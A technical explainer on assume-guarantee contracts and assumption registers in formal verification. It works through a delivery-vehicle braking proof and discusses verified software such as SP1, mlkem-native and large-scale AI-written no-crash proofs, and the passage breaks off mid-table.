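# Assume-guarantee contracts: stating and checking what a verified component assumes about its environment

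## What an assume-guarantee contract says

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system by pairing an assumption about the part's surroundings with a guarantee about how the part behaves in them. Engineers use these contracts for software, circuits, cars and aircraft, often when several firms build the parts separately and another firm fits them together. Contracts also record what a mathematical proof of safety depends on. For example, someone can prove that a braking controller always stops a vehicle in time, but only if the road has enough grip and the sensors have enough range. The contract states both conditions as assumptions.

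### What a proof about a component establishes

To verify a component formally, an engineer describes it with a mathematical model, states the desired property as a formula, and derives the formula from the model by rules of logic, usually with a program that checks each step. A complete derivation establishes that no run of the model violates the property, whereas a test checks the component only on the inputs that the tester thought to try.

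That conclusion needs a condition if the component takes inputs, because its outputs depend on them, and for almost any useful property some input will make the component violate it. Abadi and Lamport (1994) observe in *Open Systems in TLA* that no system works as intended in a "sufficiently hostile environment". Their example is a digital circuit whose designer assumes that each wire carries 0 or 1. If an input wire arrives with a voltage halfway between the two, the output can fall outside the intended range. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives a software example, in which a program reads a number from the input system and receives a value that the number's declared type does not permit. Neither the circuit nor the program contains a mistake. Adding a second circuit to catch bad voltages would not remove the problem, because that circuit could receive bad voltages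 on its own input wires.

A theorem about a component has an if-part that describes the component's environment. The component is whatever the theorem is about, and the environment is everything it interacts with, including other components, people and the physical world. An author can write out the if-part or leave it implicit in the model. For example, a model in which every wire carries 0 or 1 contains an assumption about voltage, even though voltage appears nowhere in the model.

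### Behaviours, components and contracts

The mathematics uses little more than sets. A behaviour records the value of every variable of interest at every moment of one possible run. How much to record depends on the questions one wants to answer. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) gives the example of an amplifier with input x and output y. If only its steady operation matters, a behaviour is a pair of numbers (x, y), and an ideal amplifier with no gain is the set of all pairs in which y = x. If it matters how the signals change, a behaviour is a pair of functions of time.

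A component M is then the set of behaviours it can show. An environment E is a set of behaviours over the same variables. When the two run together, only behaviours that both permit can happen, so the combined system is the intersection M ∩ E. A property is the set of behaviours that somebody counts as acceptable, and a component has the property when all its behaviours are in that set. A stricter component is a smaller set, and a component about which nothing is known is the set of all behaviours.

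A contract is a pair C = (A, G) of such sets, the assumption A and the guarantee G. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define what it takes to satisfy one. A component M implements the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, when every behaviour of M that occurs under the assumption is one that the guarantee permits. An environment E is valid for the contract when

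E ⊆ A,

that is, when everything the environment can do falls within the assumption. From these two conditions it follows that M ∩ E ⊆ M ∩ A ⊆ G, so the component and the environment together behave as the guarantee describes.

The derivation shows why engineers use the format. One team can check M against the contract without knowing which environment the component will end up in, and another can check E without seeing the inside of M. A failed check of M is also useful because it yields a behaviour that lies in M and in A but not in G, meaning a run in which the environment satisfied the assumption but the component still violated the guarantee.

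### A delivery vehicle that must stop

Take a small delivery vehicle that drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and must stop before an obstacle in its path. The component is the braking controller, a program that receives reports from an obstacle sensor and commands the brakes. Everything else belongs to the environment, including the sensor, the brakes and the speed limiter, although all three sit on the same vehicle. The contract in words:

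*Provided that the vehicle goes no faster than 10 m/s, that the sensor reports a stationary obstacle while it is still at least 20 m ahead, and that the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 5 m/s² from the moment of the command, the vehicle comes to a standstill before it reaches the obstacle.*

For the version in symbols, let a behaviour record the position x(t) and speed v(t) of the vehicle at each time t, the fixed position p of the obstacle, the time r at which the sensor reports it, and the time b at which the controller commands the brakes. Then:

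- A is the set of behaviours in which v(t) ≤ 10 at all times, p − x(r) ≥ 20, and the deceleration is at least 5 from time b until the vehicle stands still.
- G is the set of behaviours in which the vehicle reaches v(t) = 0 at some point where x(t) < p.
- M, the controller, is the set of behaviours in which b − r ≤ 0.5: it commands the brakes within half a second of the report.

M implements (A, G) if every behaviour that lies in both M and A also lies in G. In any such behaviour, the vehicle covers at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 m between the report and the command. Braking from speed v at a constant rate a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is at most 100/10 = 10 m. The vehicle therefore stops within 15 m of where it was when the sensor reported the obstacle. The obstacle was at least 20 m away, so at least 5 m remain, and the behaviour lies in G.

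The half second is the only fact about the controller in this proof. The other numbers all come from A, but some of them would not if the component were chosen differently. If one supplier delivered the controller and brakes as a single unit, the supplier would also have to show the 5 m/s² for M, and A would cover only the speed, the sensor and whatever the brakes need from the tyres and road.

### What the formula leaves open

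The condition M ∩ A ⊆ G restricts the controller only on behaviours inside A. If the road is icy or the sensor reports late, the controller may do anything, including accelerate, and still implement the contract. Replacing the guarantee with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside A, makes this freedom explicit and gives the saturated form of the contract. The same components implement both forms, because G ∪ ¬A contains every behaviour outside A, and contains a behaviour inside A only if it is in G. The set G ∪ ¬A is also the largest implementation of the contract, since every other implementation is a subset of it.

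For the vehicle, the saturated guarantee is "the vehicle stops short of the obstacle, or it was going too fast, or the sensor reported too late, or the brakes were too weak". This is a clumsy requirement to give a programmer. Theorists like the saturated form because contracts that demand the same thing then look the same, and two contracts can be compared by comparing sets. However, Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, saturate contracts only when comparing them, partly because some formalisms for timed and physical systems cannot express "everything outside A".

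Two checks catch the crudest cases of a useless contract. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) defines a contract as consistent if some component implements it, and compatible if some environment is valid for it. With plain sets, the empty set must be excluded, because it passes every inclusion test but corresponds to a component that never runs. Consistency then means that G ∪ ¬A is not empty, and compatibility that A is not empty. Suppose the vehicle's contract assumed both a report at 20 m and a sensor with a range of 12 m. No behaviour meets both conditions, so A is empty and no environment is valid. Every controller implements this contract, including one that never brakes.

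Checking that the set is non-empty is a weak test of whether a component can be built. For example, a contract might assume nothing and require only that the vehicle stop before the obstacle. The set G is not empty, since it contains all the runs in which obstacles happen to appear far away, and a "component" equal to G satisfies the formula. But that component would have to control where obstacles appear, which no controller can do. Benveniste and colleagues therefore stipulate that components cannot constrain their environment, but the set notation does not enforce this. The tool OCRA, from the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, therefore has a separate check for it. Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta (2013), in *OCRA*, call this check receptiveness, which means that the component must be able to accept every input that a valid environment might send.

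Treating a behaviour as a whole run has another odd consequence. Suppose the vehicle drives for an hour and its brakes fade in the fortieth minute. The whole run then lies outside A, so M ∩ A ⊆ G does not rule out a collision in the tenth minute, when the brakes were fine. Abadi and Lamport avoid this with a stricter definition. If the environment has met the assumption up to step n, the component must meet the guarantee up to step n + 1, so the component may fail only after the environment has. They also argue that the looser formula admits no additional real components, because a component could take advantage of the difference only by predicting that its environment would violate the assumption. The stricter definition matters when contracts are combined and two components each rely on the other.

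### Premise or obligation

In a specification, "assume" can mean either of two things, and the formula M ∩ A ⊆ G fits both.

On one reading, the assumption is a premise. The contract means "if A, then G", and a proof need only show that the component satisfies this statement. Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta find this reading in most of the research on assume-guarantee proofs, where the components are already known and the assumption is used to split one large proof into several small ones. They report that such premises are called "weak" assumptions in contract-based design, and that AGREE, another tool for checking contracts in system designs, uses them.

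On the other reading, the assumption is an obligation on the environment. Whoever builds the component must ensure that M ∩ A ⊆ G, and whoever supplies its environment must ensure that E ⊆ A. If the environment breaks the assumption, the design is wrong even if the component meets its own requirement. Cimatti and Tonetta's proof system and OCRA both use this reading.

The same components implement (A, G) and the contract that assumes nothing and guarantees G ∪ ¬A. Anyone who treats assumptions as premises therefore has no reason to distinguish the two contracts. They differ if assumptions are obligations, because (A, G) requires someone to supply an environment that satisfies A, while the other contract accepts any environment.

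Cimatti and Tonetta use a standard example from aircraft safety guidance, a wheel-braking system in which two redundant signals carry the position of the pilot's brake pedal to a computer. The contract guarantees that the brakes respond to a change of signal within 10 units of time, assuming that the two signals always agree and that the system never has more than one fault. With these assumptions as premises, the theorem is true of an aircraft with two simultaneous faults but guarantees nothing about its brakes. If the assumptions are also treated as obligations, then after the proof the designer of the pedal has to show that the signals agree, and somebody has to find evidence, presumably from failure rates, that double faults are rare enough to ignore.

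The same happens to the delivery vehicle in the rain. If the wet road allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the vehicle still covers 5 m before the brakes act and then needs 100/6 ≈ 16.7 m to stop, for a total of 21.7 m. The obstacle is 20 m away at the moment of the report, so the vehicle hits it at about 3 m/s. The theorem about the controller remains true. A safety claim about a real vehicle on a real road therefore needs the obligation reading, because the premise reading omits E ⊆ A.

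The word "obligation" fits naturally when the environment is another supplier's product, but less well when it is a road. Benveniste and colleagues, in their 2015 presentation, describe technical contracts as a complement to the legal contracts between a manufacturer and its suppliers. No such contract binds the weather or passers-by, so the obligation there falls on the people who deploy the vehicle. They can keep it off wet roads, measure the grip, or accept the risk knowingly.

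### Where the idea comes from

Proofs of programs have stated assumptions for almost as long as such proofs have existed. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), built on work by Robert Floyd and introduced the notation P {Q} R: if P is true before the program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes, provided that it does finish. Hoare called P the "preconditions of successful use". A proof also depends on conditions outside P. It applies only on a machine whose arithmetic obeys the axioms that the proof uses, for instance about what happens when a number grows too large to store, and Hoare wanted any axiom peculiar to one kind of machine listed among the preconditions. A precondition covers only the moment when the program starts. That is enough for a program that runs alone, but programs that run side by side can disturb one another at any time. Misra and Chandy,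 in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), considered networks of processes that communicate only by messages, and specified each process by a pair of assertions. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), treated the harder case of programs that share memory. Jones added to the specification a rely-condition, which records how much interference the developer may assume, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the interference the program itself may cause. Abadi and Lamport credit Amir Pnueli with the first use of temporal logic, a logic for statements about what is always or eventually true, to write specifications of this kind.

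The word "contract" came from Bertrand Meyer, who from 1986 promoted "design by contract" alongside the Eiffel programming language. A routine's precondition is a duty of the code that calls it and a benefit to the routine, which need not handle the excluded cases. Cimatti and Tonetta trace their obligation reading to Meyer. In 2007, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone extended the idea from software to whole machines as part of a European project called SPEEDS. By then, carmakers and aircraft makers were assembling products from subsystems that other firms had designed, and they found errors late, when they combined the subsystems. The 2007 theory does not restrict what a behaviour records, so it covers logic, timing, faults and continuous physical motion. *Contracts for System Design* (2018), a monograph by Benveniste, Caillaud and eight colleagues, later brought the competing versions of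 the theory under common definitions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach to AI safety with the same structure. Developers would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world outside it, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability of harm. In contract terms, the AI system corresponds to M, the world model roughly to A, and the specification to G, while the verifier establishes M ∩ A ⊆ G or a probabilistic counterpart. For the delivery vehicle, the world model would contain the laws of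 motion, the 5 m/s² and the 20 m, and the calculation that ends in 15 m would be the verifier's proof. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, but argues that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Whether anyone can build an adequate world model for an open-ended setting is in dispute. The paper also requires the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. The vehicle's model falls short of that if the purpose is to keep the vehicle from touching the obstacle, because it contains no other traffic, and a lorry could hit the stationary vehicle from behind and push it the remaining 5 m.

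## Writing down what a safety proof takes for granted

The contract for the delivery vehicle states assumptions about its speed, sensor and brakes, but the proof that the vehicle stops in time depends on other conditions too. The obstacle must not move, no other program may release the brakes, and the compiler must not change what the controller's code does. Somebody has to find these conditions and write each one down as a clause to check before anyone can judge how far the proof applies on a real road. The resulting list is called an assumption register.

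### From a proof to a list of assumptions

One way to draw up a register is to go through the proof and write a clause for each input, each constant, each variable the model omits and each tool the proof relies on.

The clause for an input records which values may arrive, when they may arrive, and what else can change them. The controller's only input is the sensor's report, which the contract already requires to arrive while the obstacle is at least 20 m away. Data types and notation also restrict inputs. In the contract's formulas, the vehicle's position x(t) varies with time, but the obstacle's position p is a single number. This notation can't describe a moving obstacle, so the formula for A has no clause about the obstacle standing still.

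In a computer-checked proof, some conditions appear as hypotheses in the theorem's statement, and others as axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. Gunton (2026) points out in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that a theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it depends on, even indirectly, and that an inconsistent axiom makes every statement provable. The axioms behind a theorem's lemmas therefore belong in the register too.

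The constants in the vehicle's proof are 10 m/s, 0.5 s, 20 m and 5 m/s². For each, the engineer works out what must be true in the world for the number to be right. On a level road, tyres can slow a vehicle by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s². A deceleration of 5 m/s² therefore needs μ ≥ 0.51. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, so the vehicle needs μ ≥ 0.56. The 5 m/s² figure thus depends on the brakes, the road surface and the slope, which different people control.

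Omitted variables are harder to find because they do not appear in the proof. It helps to go through the calculation and look for a physical change that would make each step false. For example, the braking distance v²/(2a) is right only if the brakes reach full force at once. Real brakes take time to build up pressure, and at 10 m/s every tenth of a second of delay adds a metre to the stopping distance. For software, *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) lists questions to settle before proving anything about a queue that several programs use at once. Can a request for memory fail? Which operations happen in one uninterruptible step? Can a function called by the queue call the queue again? Someone who leaves these questions out of the model still assumes an answer to each, usually the convenient one.

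The tools are the proof checker, the compiler, and any translator that turns the code or specification into the checker's language. Together with the hardware, they form the trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not prove.

An AI model can do part of this work. SP1 Hypercube, from the company Succinct Labs, produces short cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, and several teams have proved theorems about its design. After testing exposed a bug in it, Alex Hicks gave an AI agent the bug as an example and asked it to list every theorem with its goal and assumptions, and to assess each against the official specification of the processor. Gunton reports that this exposed faults nobody would have caught by reading the hypotheses. In one case, the theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte. AI models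 are less reliable when they write the assumptions themselves. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a verification tool. Some of the specifications omitted assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

### Kinds of clause

It is worth sorting the clauses, because each kind calls for different evidence.

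- Numerical bounds limit a quantity, such as friction of at least 0.51 or an input file of less than 64 megabytes. Measurements support them, and so do programs that reject values outside the range.
- Timing clauses limit when something happens or how long it takes. The proof needs the slowest case, so an average response time is no evidence for "within half a second".
- Exclusion clauses rule out interference, as in "nothing else writes to the brake command".
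- Absence-of-feedback clauses state that the component's own actions do not alter the conditions it relies on. If pedestrians learn that the vehicle always stops, they may step out closer to it, and the sensor can then no longer report them at 20 m. The queue that gets a second call in the middle of the first is a software example.
- Fidelity clauses state that the model matches the real thing closely enough, for instance that a processor executes each instruction as the model describes.
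- Tool clauses state that the compiler, the translators and the proof checker contain no error that affects the result.

Fidelity clauses are easy to forget because a proof checker accepts a model whether or not it matches the real system. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked the AI model Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Etcd has its own implementation of Raft, a published method for keeping such copies in agreement. Claude returned roughly the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's implementation. Formal models written by the leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

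### Assumptions in words that the component lacks

An engineer can search the controller's code thoroughly and still miss an assumption, because the code has no variable for it. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson dealt with this problem in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave later summed up its message: when it comes to requirements, the environment is "the only thing". Their scheme separates three descriptions. The requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world. The specification S describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, in terms of signals that both share. The domain assumptions D describe how the world itself behaves. The design is right if

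D, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from D and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula. In contract terms, D plays the part of the assumption and R that of the guarantee, while S is what the programmer has to achieve. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification as giving the programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing more about the environment. This is convenient, but it also means that a programmer who works from S alone has no reason to notice when D is false.

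Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, illustrates the scheme with a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is that the handbrake comes off when the engine speeds up. The specification is that the controller sets its brake signal to "off" when its engine signal reads "up". Deriving the requirement from the specification takes two assumptions in D. The first is that the engine signal reads "up" whenever the engine speeds up, and the second is that the brake comes off when the brake signal is "off".

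However, the machine is meant to release the brake when the driver wants to set off, so D must also state that the engine speeds up only then. This is false, because the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A driver who parks on a hill with the engine running could switch on the air conditioner and start to roll. The controller's vocabulary consists of an engine signal and a brake signal, so nobody can write the missing condition in it. Van Lamsweerde concludes that the air conditioner belongs in the analysis, although it seems unrelated to handbrakes.

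The accident involving Lufthansa flight 2904 in Warsaw followed the same pattern. A computer held back the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, until it detected a landing. It did this partly by measuring how far the landing gear was compressed. The crew had increased their approach speed because of a windshear warning, and the aircraft touched down so lightly that the left leg did not compress enough. *Appendix: Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* gives the resulting delay as about nine seconds. The computer had no direct measurement of whether the aircraft was on the runway, so its design relied on the assumption, false on that landing, that an aircraft on the runway would have compressed its landing gear enough.

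The set notation for contracts has the same limit. A behaviour records only the chosen variables, so "the road is dry" cannot be expressed as a set of behaviours of x, v, p, r and b. An engineer can add a variable for the state of the road, or keep "deceleration of at least 5 m/s²" in the contract and put "this vehicle reaches 5 m/s² on dry asphalt" in the register as a separate clause. The second choice keeps the proof simple, but the proof's connection to the road then depends on the clause in the register, which is outside the proof.

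Van Lamsweerde also sorts statements about the world by kind, which helps in deciding what to do about each. Domain properties, such as laws of nature, always hold. Domain hypotheses describe the world but can turn out false; his example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 °C. Expectations prescribe how people or devices should behave when the machine cannot force them to, and they may need written procedures or training. For the delivery vehicle, the braking-distance formula rests on a domain property, the friction of a particular street is a domain hypothesis, and "the operator keeps the vehicle off wet roads" is an expectation.

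### A register for the delivery vehicle

The last column of the register below gives the result of one example failure of a clause while all the others hold. The arithmetic is the same as in the original proof.

| Clause | Who supplies it | How it is checked | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: the vehicle never exceeds 10 m/s | Supplier of the speed limiter | Proof about the limiter's program; speed logs | At 12 m/s it needs 20.4 m and hits the obstacle at 2 m/s |
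| Detection range: the sensor reports every obstacle at 20 m or more | Sensor supplier | Trials with many kinds of object, in rain, fog and low sun | If the report comes at 12 m, it hits at about 5.5 m/s |
| Latency: the computer leaves the controller enough time to command the brakes within 0.5 s of the report | Supplier of the onboard computer | Analysis of the slowest case; time stamps | At 1.2 s it needs 22 m and hits at about 4.5 m/s |
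| Brake response: full force from the moment of the command | Brake supplier | Bench tests, repeated as the brakes wear | With 0.2 s of delay it needs 17 m and still stops in time |
| Friction: μ is at least 0.51 on level road and 0.56 on a 5% descent | Operator, by choice of route and weather | Friction measurements; test stops | On a wet road that allows 3 m/s², it hits at about 3 m/s |
| Stillness: the obstacle does not move until the vehicle has stopped, 2.5 s after the report | Nobody | Video surveys of the route | A cyclist who approaches at 4 m/s meets it at a closing speed of about 8 m/s |
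| Exclusion: no other program releases the brakes or drives the motor | Firm that assembles the vehicle | Inspection of every program with access to them | The vehicle may not stop at all |
| No feedback: people do not step out closer because they expect it to stop | Nobody | Records of where people step out, compared over months | A person who steps out 8 m ahead is hit at about 8.4 m/s |
| Fidelity: the vehicle moves as the equations predict | Author of the model | Comparison of measured and predicted stops | The 5 m that remain after a stop may not exist |
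| Tools: the compiler and proof checker work correctly | Authors of the tools | A second checker; tests of the compiled program | The proof may not apply to the program on the vehicle |

The second column can expose errors in the contract itself. The assumption A makes the environment wholly responsible for a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² from the brake command until the vehicle stands still. But the brakes slow the vehicle only while the controller keeps commanding them. A controller that stopped commanding them after one second would violate A, and so it would still implement the contract. The brake supplier is responsible for the force that the brakes deliver on command, but the controller's supplier must guarantee that the command lasts until standstill.

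Two clauses have no supplier. Nobody can promise that an obstacle will stand still, but the clause that assumes this is stricter than safety requires. A pedestrian who walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m in the 2.5 seconds before it stops, which leaves 1.25 m between them. The engineer can compute how far to loosen the clause.

Small failures also add up, which the last column doesn't show because each entry considers only one failure. Neither a brake delay of 0.2 s nor the approaching pedestrian causes a collision alone, but together they do. The vehicle now needs 17 m and 2.7 s to stop, and the pedestrian covers about 4 m of the 20 m in that time. The vehicle is still moving at about 2 m/s when it hits the pedestrian.

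### What published proofs list

Several published proofs of working software come with a list of this kind. mlkem-native is an open-source implementation of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that quantum computers should not be able to break. Its developers warn that formal verification is "never absolute" and refer readers to a separate soundness document, which distinguishes three gaps. The formal specification may differ from what was intended, the model may differ from the real system (for example, in how it describes an Arm or x86 processor), and the proof tool may be wrong. Cryptographers can look for errors in the specification by reading it, but only a comparison with real chips can reveal errors in the model, and the natural way to guard against errors in the proof tool is to use a second proof checker.

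The soundness document is also needed because the project proves different things about different parts of the code. Amazon Web Services (2026) lists 191 proofs that establish memory safety and type safety for the C code of mlkem-native. The C code could satisfy all of them and still compute a wrong key. Another 36 proofs, in a different tool, establish that the assembly code computes the right result, uses memory safely and runs in time that does not depend on secrets. The link between the two tools is a further assumption that somebody has to discharge.

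Apple went further with corecrypto, the cryptographic library on its more than 2.5 billion active devices. In May 2026, it published proofs that the C code and hand-written assembly for ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA compute what the official standards prescribe. Its engineers translated the standards into the proof language by hand, so the first of the three gaps depends on whether they read the standards correctly. Apple also states what it did not prove. It assumes that the compiler translates the verified C code correctly. One of its tools could not cover every message length for ML-DSA, so Apple tests the rest. It also uses testing and simulation to check for leaks of secret information. Some of the most useful contract clauses were numerical bounds on the values passed between subroutines. Two subroutines can each be correct on their stated inputs while the first produces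 values outside the range that the second accepts. While working on the proofs, Apple found a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that in rare cases let values leave their expected range and would have produced wrong results.

### The machine in the proof and the machine on the desk

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied proofs on a much larger scale, to the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs, which Claude wrote. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to find crashes. For 239 of these test entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every permitted input, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology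 news site, puts their total length at about 180 million lines.

The new theorems cover all inputs, rather than the sample a fuzz test tries, but only under the conditions listed in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026). The input must be smaller than 64 megabytes, and the program has a fixed memory budget. The program runs as a single thread, with all its libraries built into one file, on models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. OpenNET notes that the proofs do not cover faults from multithreading, libraries loaded at run time or misbehaving hardware. The theorems also cover only the chosen entry points, so the same library may contain bugs elsewhere.

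Most people don't use the libraries under these conditions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run them on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, at run time. The proofs instead cover programs built with musl, a smaller C library. A typical user who relies on the theorems therefore also assumes that a different processor, C library and compiled program introduce no new fault.

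Leip describes a project by the security companies Zellic and V12 that removes part of this gap. They proved how a complete program behaves on an x86 processor with glibc built in, from its start to its exit. Their register is short and unusually specific:

- the processor is the model in the team's own development machine;
- a small piece of code that the kernel supplies to every program is the version on their test system, or absent;
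- the kernel never refuses a request for memory;
- nothing outside the program interferes with it;
- nobody has changed glibc's tuning settings.

The clause about the processor is needed because glibc chooses between several versions of the same function depending on the chip. On the team's machine, the string comparison function has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in musl on RISC-V. On another chip, glibc may run different code, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also holds if the program crashes during glibc's start-up, before the main part of the program begins. A user who cares about availability would have to notice this in the guarantee, because no assumption mentions it.

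### One hypothesis in SP1

In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and the firm Nethermind had verified 62 of SP1's processor instructions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Gunton catalogued everything that the theorems rest on. The trusted base includes Lean's own kernel, the official RISC-V specification, and the programs that translate this specification and SP1's design into Lean. The theorems also rest on four axioms. Two switch off optional features, and the other two assert that checks of memory permissions always succeed. Gunton considers these last two true of SP1 and explains that they are axioms only because Lean could not work through a loop within its computing limits.

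Individual theorems also have hypotheses, for instance that a memory address lies within the available memory. Each theorem covers one instruction, and Succinct stated that it had not verified the machinery that joins the instructions into a complete run.

One hypothesis concerned JALR, an instruction that adds a number to the contents of a register and jumps to the resulting address. The theorem assumes that the sum is a multiple of 4. The RISC-V specification allows an odd sum and requires the processor to clear its lowest bit before jumping, but SP1 omitted that step. The theorem, though correct, does not apply to odd sums because they make the hypothesis false, and SP1 crashed on them in testing. A standard suite of processor tests exposed the fault, which Succinct then fixed.

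A comment beside the hypothesis noted that it could be proved with a newer version of the design. Such a proof would show only that SP1 accepts no other sums, not whether legitimate programs produce them, which was the question that mattered to users. The practical danger was limited, because compilers rarely produce such jumps and the fault made SP1 reject valid runs rather than accept false ones. Gunton counts complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. JALR is not among them, because its hypothesis excludes valid inputs. The other ten have no theorem, an unfinished proof, the wrong specification or, in one case, contradictory hypotheses.

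### Assumptions about other road users

The developers of a processor model or compiler can answer for it, but nobody can answer for the assumption that an obstacle will stay still. Developers of self-driving cars face this problem with all other road users. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do in a set of driving scenarios. Developers must consider these assumptions when they build the models they use to assess whether an automated vehicle drives safely.

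The 2022 edition is still in force. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the working group had published an amendment, 2846a, as an approved draft, and that the formal version would follow in the summer. The group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. The amendment adds scenarios for lane changes and more types of road user. A companion document from April 2025, IEEE 3321, explains how to decide which assumptions apply to a scene, how to update them as the scene changes, and how to choose and validate their numerical values.

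The standard would help with one row of the vehicle's register. Its approach suggests replacing "the obstacle does not move" with a limit on how fast a pedestrian or cyclist can be expected to approach. It would not help with the detection range, because IEEE's working group places errors of perception and prediction outside the standard's scope. The group also does not promise that a vehicle built to the standard is safe overall. Deciding what is "reasonably foreseeable" also involves a choice, because any limit on a cyclist's speed leaves out some faster cyclist, and the people who deploy the vehicle accept that risk when they adopt the limit.

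### What makes a clause testable

"The road has adequate grip" is a poor clause because two engineers could inspect the same road and disagree about whether its grip is adequate. The clause needs an observable quantity, a threshold, a period for which each measurement counts, and an owner who must act on the result. For example, it could require a friction coefficient of at least 0.51 on level road. If the instrument can be wrong by 0.05, the reading has to be at least 0.56. Rain can change the grip, so the clause might let each measurement count until the next rain, and for a week at most. The owner could be the operator's shift manager, who takes the vehicle off the route when the latest reading is too low or too old.

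It helps to state the assumption in terms of the quantity the proof needs. The proof uses the deceleration only to show that the vehicle stops within 10 m of the brake command, so the clause can state that the vehicle does this from any speed up to 10 m/s. A tester can check this with a tape measure on the real road with the real brakes, and the measured distance includes any delay in the brakes. The new clause is also easier to satisfy than the old one. A vehicle that slows by 4 m/s² for the first half second and by 7 m/s² after that violates the original assumption, but it stops from 10 m/s in about 9 m.

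Exclusion clauses need a different approach, because a year of logs in which no other program sent a brake command does not show that none ever will. The firm that assembles the vehicle can add a gateway that passes brake commands only from the controller. The clause then describes a single device, and the gateway's supplier can prove that it holds. Clauses about feedback are harder, since people cannot get used to a vehicle before it is on the street. The operator can only set a limit in advance, record how far ahead of the vehicle people step out, and compare the figures with the limit each month.

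There is no direct way to measure whether the register is complete. But a clause is missing if a test stop goes wrong even though every listed clause held and the controller met its specification.

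## Computing the weakest assumption under which a component is safe

The delivery vehicle's register assumes that the obstacle stands still, although the vehicle would also stop in time for a pedestrian who walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. An engineer can find out how far to loosen such a clause by working out, from the component and its guarantee, which environments are safe. The weakest assumption is the condition that all safe environments meet and all unsafe ones violate.

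If a guessed assumption is too weak, it admits an environment in which the vehicle crashes, and the engineer finds out because the proof fails. If it is too strong, the proof succeeds and nobody notices that the contract rejects good equipment. For example, the clause that requires a report at 20 m rules out a sensor with a range of 16 m, although the vehicle needs only 15 m to stop on a dry road. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) calls an assumption safe if the component keeps its guarantee in every environment that meets the assumption, and permissive if it admits every environment in which the component keeps its guarantee. The weakest assumption is both, so it rejects only environments in which the component could break its guarantee.

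The weakest assumption contains only environment conditions that are safe for everything the component might do. In set notation, G ∪ ¬M is the largest set E for which M ∩ E ⊆ G, but it is not the weakest assumption, because whether a run belongs to it can depend on the component's behavior as well as the environment's. Suppose the sensor's range is 14 m. If the controller reacts in 0.3 s, the vehicle stops within 13 m, and the run belongs to G. If the controller takes the full 0.5 s that its specification allows, the vehicle needs 15 m and hits the obstacle. The sensor does not affect the controller's reaction time, so the assumption must exclude the 14 m sensor altogether.

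### The formula for the vehicle

Let v be the vehicle's speed, ρ the controller's longest reaction time, w the speed at which the obstacle approaches, and d the distance at which the sensor reports it. The letter b, which stood for the time of the brake command in the original contract, now stands for the braking rate. As in the original proof, the vehicle covers vρ before the brakes act and v²/(2b) while it brakes. It stops after a time of ρ + v/b, in which the obstacle covers w(ρ + v/b). The gap between them shrinks until the vehicle stands still, so if any gap remains at that moment, they have not touched. The detection distance must therefore satisfy

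d ≥ vρ + v²/(2b) + w(ρ + v/b).

With exact equality, the two touch just as the vehicle stops, so in practice the sensor needs a little more. If d is smaller, a controller that takes the full reaction time will hit an obstacle that keeps coming. The inequality therefore excludes only harmful combinations. With v = 10 m/s and ρ = 0.5 s, it gives these four results:

| Road | Obstacle | Vehicle covers | Obstacle covers | Detection distance needed |
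|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, b = 5 m/s² | Still | 15 m | 0 m | 15 m |
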